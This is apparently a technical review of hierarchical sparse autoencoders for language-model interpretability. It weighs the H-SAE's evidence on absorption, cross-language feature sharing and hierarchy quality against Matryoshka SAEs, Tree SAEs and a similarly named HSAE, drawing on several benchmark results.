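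Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed badly. The first checks whether switching off the features for one class harms a probe for that class more than probes for related classes. The second checks whether switching off features can remove a bias from a probe. Scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained for longer, and the second ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an artificial one with perfect features. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify text. This version used 113 datasets instead of the original five, but still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

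Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it diagnoses a specific failure instead of measuring general quality, so the audit gives no direct reason to distrust the H-SAE's absorption result. But it does show why repeated runs matter. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on many of the measures the best variant was different for each seed. Muchane and colleagues don't mention repeating their training with different seeds. This matters less for their reconstruction results, because reconstruction measures were among the few that reliably distinguished Chanin's variants.

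### The translation test

Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate features across languages. A flat SAE may learn one feature for an English full stop and another for a French one, although the language model shares many features between languages. An H-SAE could instead use one parent feature for full stops and represent any differences between languages in its children.

In one experiment, the researchers took 1,000 English sequences of 16 to 48 tokens from the training data and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate them into French, Spanish and German. For each version, they recorded the eight features that fired most strongly on the last token. To compare two languages, they counted the features that appeared in only one of the two lists. This count ranges from 0 for identical lists to 16 for lists with no features in common.

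| Language pair | Flat SAE | H-SAE | Extra features shared by the H-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.772 | 8.448 | 0.66 |
| English and Spanish | 9.598 | 8.190 | 0.70 |
| English and German | 10.938 | 9.372 | 0.78 |
| French and Spanish | 7.170 | 5.748 | 0.71 |
| French and German | 9.038 | 7.306 | 0.87 |
| Spanish and German | 9.270 | 7.476 | 0.90 |

The last column is half the difference between the two counts, because each additional shared feature removes one unmatched feature from each list. English and French shared about 3.1 of the eight features on average in the flat SAE, and about 3.8 in the H-SAE. The H-SAE did better for all six pairs, but by less than one feature in eight.

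The paper doesn't specify whether child features could appear among the top eight. If they couldn't, the test compared the H-SAE's general features with a flat SAE's mix of general and specific ones, and we would expect general features to overlap more. Even if child features could appear, few may have ranked high enough, since they often fire weakly.

Features can also score well on this test just by being broad, whether or not they mean anything. An SAE in which the same eight features were always strongest would get a perfect score of 0. Muchane and colleagues do not report a control comparing unrelated sentences, which would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance. Some of the remaining differences may also come from word order, since the last token of a German sentence may not correspond to the last token of its English translation.

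### Do the children form a hierarchy?

The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. In one, a "marriage" parent has children for "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage". The parent fires on text about weddings in several languages, including the Serbian word "svadba" and the Hindi word "Shaadi". The children's top examples mostly fit their labels, but they also include a proposed tie-up involving Oracle and a place called Bridal Falls.

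Another parent represents airports and has children for US airports, airport size and the token "airport" itself. Muchane and colleagues mention a "Bay Area" parent with a child for Stanford. The children are clearly related to their parents, but few are kinds of the parent concept in the way that a corgi is a kind of dog. Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, for example, and divorce is the end of a marriage. The H-SAE seems to learn topics and subtopics more readily than strict categories.

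Two comparisons suggest why this could still be useful. On a token about the ratings company Nielsen, the H-SAE activated a parent feature for media ratings, with child features for specific agencies, while a flat SAE with 8k features had only the general ratings feature. On a token about the creator of the Smurfs, the H-SAE combined a parent feature for words that sound like "pay", a child feature for the token "Pey" and a separate feature for comic books. None of the 32 active features in a flat SAE with 16k features represented comic books, but one represented parts of artists' names.

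Muchane and colleagues describe this behaviour as typical and provide hundreds more visualisations with their code. But they chose to show cases in which the children fired strongly, and they do not report how often children are meaningful or narrower than their parents overall. The reconstruction results imply that the children carry useful information overall, because the H-SAE could hardly beat a flat SAE of the same width if its children were always close to zero. That information may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

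Researchers usually score large numbers of features with automated interpretability, in which one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict where the feature will fire. Muchane and colleagues avoided this method because Heap and colleagues had argued in 2025 that its scores are misleading, particularly for abstract features. *AbsTopK* (2025) omits the scores for a similar reason. Later evidence supports this decision. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs with random features scored as well as trained ones, although Chanin also found that the scores change little across repeated measurements.

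A more specific test could have avoided some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write one rule for a narrow feature and another for the broader feature above it. They then checked on new tokens whether the broad rule matched the narrow feature's tokens, and whether the narrow rule excluded the rest of the broad feature's tokens. Of the 40 pairs whose broader feature fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% passed, including "Reuters" under "news media". No pair passed when they replaced the broader feature with an unrelated one of the same size. The same test would work on an H-SAE, whose architecture already pairs parent and child features.

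## How the H-SAE compares with Matryoshka SAEs and other hierarchical designs

The H-SAE gets its hierarchy by building pairs of parent and child features into the architecture. The best-known alternative is the Matryoshka SAE, which keeps a single dictionary and changes only the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

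### The Matryoshka loss

The features of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order. Training requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger portion that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary, like Russian nesting dolls. The loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αLₐᵤₓ

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the portion sizes. Lₐᵤₓ is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which revives dead features. For Gemma 2 2B, the portion sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE selects its active features once, from the whole dictionary, and each smaller reconstruction leaves out those that come later in the order.

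The earlier example, in which an elephant token has the vector a + e, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose "animal" is among the first 2,048 features and "elephant" comes later. If "elephant" absorbs "animal", the full reconstruction is still exact, but the first 2,048 features contribute nothing, so that portion has a squared error of 2. If "animal" stays active, that portion is missing only e and its squared error is 1. Absorption therefore raises the loss for every portion that includes "animal" but not "elephant".

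The protection depends on where the boundaries fall. If both features are among the first 2,048, every portion includes both, and the loss does nothing to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing random portion sizes for each batch, which moves the boundaries, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

The Matryoshka SAE was trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 and compared with several flat designs, including BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features per token. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while BatchTopK split the same information across three.

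However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. When more features were active, Gemma predicted text about as well from either SAE's reconstructions. The Matryoshka SAE also did much better on Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, but these are the two measures that failed Chanin's audit, so the absorption result is better evidence.

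For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, a flat SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a flat SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general feature for female words still fired on both names.

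Google DeepMind has since adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models.

### What the H-SAE adds to this idea

The H-SAE's parents-only term makes its loss a two-level version of the Matryoshka loss. The main difference is that a Matryoshka SAE weights every portion equally, while the H-SAE gives the parents-only error a weight of 0.1.

The H-SAE also has a fixed tree and gated children. A Matryoshka SAE has only earlier and later features, so researchers have to infer a tree after training. The forum post *matryoshka sparse autoencoders* describes one method. For a possible parent A and child B, the method computes the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on the tokens where B is active. It then multiplies the similarity by the ratio of B's maximum activation to A's, to remove children that barely fire. Pairs that score above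 0.6 are kept, so the resulting tree depends on the choice of threshold.

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't have the H-SAE's limits of one parent per child and one active child per parent. But it doesn't guarantee that the "animal" feature fires whenever the "elephant" feature does, and like a flat SAE, it has to score its whole dictionary on every token.

Muchane and colleagues did not test the H-SAE against a Matryoshka SAE. The two papers' results can't show which design is better, because the experiments used different layers, training texts and dictionary sizes, and only the H-SAE could use more active entries than its baseline.

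### A direct comparison on images

The first direct comparison came a year after the H-SAE paper and used images instead of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on the internal representations of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. They used one vector per image from CLIP and DINOv2, and residual-stream vectors for patches of each image from Gemma-4.

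Two of the six types were Matryoshka SAEs. The design by Bussmann and colleagues uses nested dictionaries. The other, from Zaigrajew (2025), uses nested sparsity. The whole dictionary is always available, but the SAE has to reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest features, then its 128 strongest, and so on. The remaining types were a flat TopK SAE, the H-SAE, EWG-SAE and Matching Pursuit SAE. EWG-SAE penalises activity more in some groups of features than in others. Matching Pursuit SAE picks features one at a time to explain whatever is still missing from the reconstruction.

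Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy and a score for each:

| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (monosemanticity) | How similar the images that activate a feature are to one another |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a child has higher monosemanticity than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the top images for children of the same parent are |
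| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child |

The abstractness score treats a feature as specific if its images are all alike. This assumption is crude, but it works on the human-made class hierarchy of ImageNet, a standard image collection, where 94% of child classes scored as more specific than their parents.

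Of these designs, only the H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked a child to a parent if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred when the parent was also active. They then removed small isolated groups and parents with an implausible number of children. The table shows averages over three training runs, and its hierarchy figures are for CLIP.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Deepest level | Unexplained variance, CLIP | Unexplained variance, DINOv2 |
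|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK SAE | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 10.7% | 22.2% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 11.2% | 23.2% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 13.6% | 30.4% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 0 | 0 | none | 6.1% | 14.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 11.5% | 26.5% |

The H-SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each. Its children never fired without their parents, and active parents usually had an active child, but both results follow from the architecture. The H-SAE did poorly on the scores that depend on what the features mean. Its monosemanticity was close to what random images would give. Its hierarchical abstractness was near zero, where chance would give 0.5, which means that in almost every pair the child's images had less in common than the parent's.

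Grandien and colleagues found that most of the children did not represent any coherent concept, rather than representing broad concepts at the wrong level. One parent responded to environmental scenes and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms, but their children had no clear connection to these subjects. Grandien and colleagues also averaged the CLIP vectors of each feature's top images. The averages for a pair of H-SAE features typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for most other designs. This high similarity also suggests a lack of coherence, because averages of randomly chosen images would be similar too.

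Soft absorption also persisted, since the strengths of parents and children were poorly correlated. Every design, not just the H-SAE, had many parents that became weaker as their children became stronger.

Better reconstruction was the H-SAE's main success on text, but it did not carry over to this comparison. Every design used 64 active features, which for the H-SAE meant 32 parents and 32 children, and all had about the same number of features in total. The H-SAE reconstructed slightly worse than the flat SAE on CLIP and clearly worse on DINOv2. This supports the suspicion that much of the improvement on text came from the extra active features. The H-SAE still needs less computation, at about 1.1 million multiplications per input against 4.8 million for the flat SAE, with about the same number of parameters.

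Both Matryoshka designs had more consistent activations than the flat SAE, but the nested-dictionary version learned mostly vague features. Its average monosemanticity was 0.455, close to random, compared with 0.616 for the flat SAE. Its children were no more specific than its parents.

The nested-sparsity version scored 0.598 and had by far the deepest hierarchy. One branch ran from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs, though angels were also placed under birds. However, about 1,700 features in this version overlapped so heavily with a sibling that they may be duplicates, so part of the depth probably comes from repeated concepts.

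### Whether the result carries over to language models

The H-SAE in this experiment had far fewer parents than the original. Muchane and colleagues used 16,384 parents for vectors of 2,304 dimensions. Grandien and colleagues used 361 parents for vectors of 768 dimensions, to keep the total number of features equal across designs. Since 32 parents fire on every input, the average parent was active on about 9% of images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in the original. A parent that fires this often is probably much broader than "dog", and 16 children may not be enough to divide it into recognisable kinds.

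The H-SAE was trained for over three times as many passes through the images as the other designs, but with much larger batches, so it received only about a tenth as many weight updates. Some of the incoherent children might have improved with more updates or better settings.

The method of building the trees also favored the other designs. Their scores covered only the features left after the 90% threshold and the pruning, about a sixth of the dictionary for the nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE, while the H-SAE's scores covered all of its features. But this difference can't fully explain the result, because the H-SAE's abstractness score was near zero, so there were few good pairs for any filter to keep.

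A more general reason for caution is that the nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE also scored poorly on meaning, despite doing well on text, so a design can evidently fail this test on images and still be useful for language models. But the pattern was much the same for all three models, including Gemma-4, whose residual stream is the closest to what Muchane and colleagues studied. The experiment shows that the H-SAE architecture can produce a perfectly consistent tree of meaningless children, though not that its children are meaningless on text. The examples in the original paper are too selective to rule out such a tree for Gemma 2 2B.

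### Tree SAE: a child should share its parent's meaning

Cao and colleagues give a reason to expect such failures. Most methods for finding parent and child features rely on what they call activation coverage: the parent is active whenever the child is. They argue that this is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relationship.

In one SAE, a feature for time fired on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Three other features appeared to be its children because they fired only when it did. Two were more specific time features, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It met this coverage rule because the time feature was also weakly active on those words. Another feature, with no apparent meaning, fired on 20% of all tokens and so qualified as the parent of many unrelated features. The H-SAE can have the same problem because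 its gate enforces only coverage.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires and take its weights as the true direction of the child's concept, d*. The score for a pair is

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both features help to build the child's concept. "Monday" would pass under "time", since a vector for Monday should contain some of the "time" direction, but "Republican" would not.

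This condition is not enough by itself either. A feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the Monday probe better than the time feature did, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". The coverage rule excludes the prefix feature because it does not fire on everything the Monday feature fires on.

The Tree SAE is designed to meet both conditions. It gates children as the H-SAE does, and its loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one parent, one child and one concept of length 1. If the loss includes only the error of the full reconstruction, the child can represent the concept alone and the parent can contribute nothing without raising the loss. If the loss also includes the parent's own error, a parent that contributes nothing adds 1. The H-SAE has a similar term but weights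 it by 0.1, so the same parent would add only 0.1.

The Tree SAE also moves children between parents during training. Each parent accumulates the reconstruction error of the inputs on which it fires, and an algorithm assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most error per child. For example, if one parent has accumulated an error of 12 and another 4, three of four children go to the first. Only children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens move. In a four-level Tree SAE, this left almost no dead features, whereas 8% of the third level stayed dead without it.

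Cao and colleagues tested SAEs with about 24,600 features on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B. They counted a pair as hierarchical if the parent and child were both among the five features closest to the child's probe direction. Tree SAEs had many more such pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and had about as little absorption as the Matryoshka SAE. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases of the parent concept. Cao and colleagues designed both the test and the SAE around the same condition, which probably helped Tree SAEs score well. But the Matryoshka SAE has nearly the same loss and did worse, which suggests that gating is useful when the loss also ties the parent to the child's meaning.

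### Luo and colleagues' HSAE: a parent as the sum of its children

Luo and colleagues chose a different relationship between parent and child. Their HSAE, which is unrelated to the H-SAE despite the name, trains four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each one reconstructs the input by itself, and most features in the larger SAEs have a parent in the next smaller one. For each parent p with a set of children C, the loss includes

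0.01 ‖f_p(x) − Σ_{c∈C} f_c(x)‖²

where f is a feature's contribution to the reconstruction, its activation multiplied by its direction. Training also replaces 5% of parents' contributions, chosen at random, with the sum of their children's, so that the two become interchangeable.

In the H-SAE, "dog" and "corgi given dog" add up to the vector for a corgi. In Luo and colleagues' HSAE, the "corgi" feature contains the whole vector, and the "dog" feature, which is in another SAE, is a coarser description of the same thing. Parents and children therefore don't compete for places among the active features, but a child can fire without its parent.

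At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Muchane and colleagues used, the parent was active in 80% of the cases where the child was. The figure was 73% for separately trained SAEs whose features Luo and colleagues matched afterwards. On Qwen3 4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%, so children usually fired without their parents.

The HSAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. In the largest of the four SAEs, trained at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, explained variance was 71.0%, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary SAE of the same size. The average absorption fraction fell from 15.6% to 7.8%, although Luo and colleagues had not designed the HSAE to reduce absorption. In the smallest SAE, where absorption is rare, the fraction was slightly higher than in the baseline.

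Neither Luo and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested the H-SAE. Both describe their own design as the first of its kind, although the H-SAE came out in June 2025, eight months before the earlier of the two. Luo and colleagues did test the H-SAE's most distinctive choice, a tree that never changes. They predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and measured how often this was wrong. The mismatch score was 36.1 for separately trained SAEs, 21.3 for their full HSAE and 24.2 when they fixed the tree early in training, so the fixed tree kept about 80% of the improvement. Requiring every feature to have a parent, as the H-SAE does for its children, raised the score by a similar amount, to 24.0.

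These figures suggest that a rigid tree hurts performance but doesn't make the method unworkable. The H-SAE's tree is more rigid than the one in this test, though, because Luo and colleagues fixed theirs after the features had begun to form, while the H-SAE assigns 16 children to every parent before training starts.
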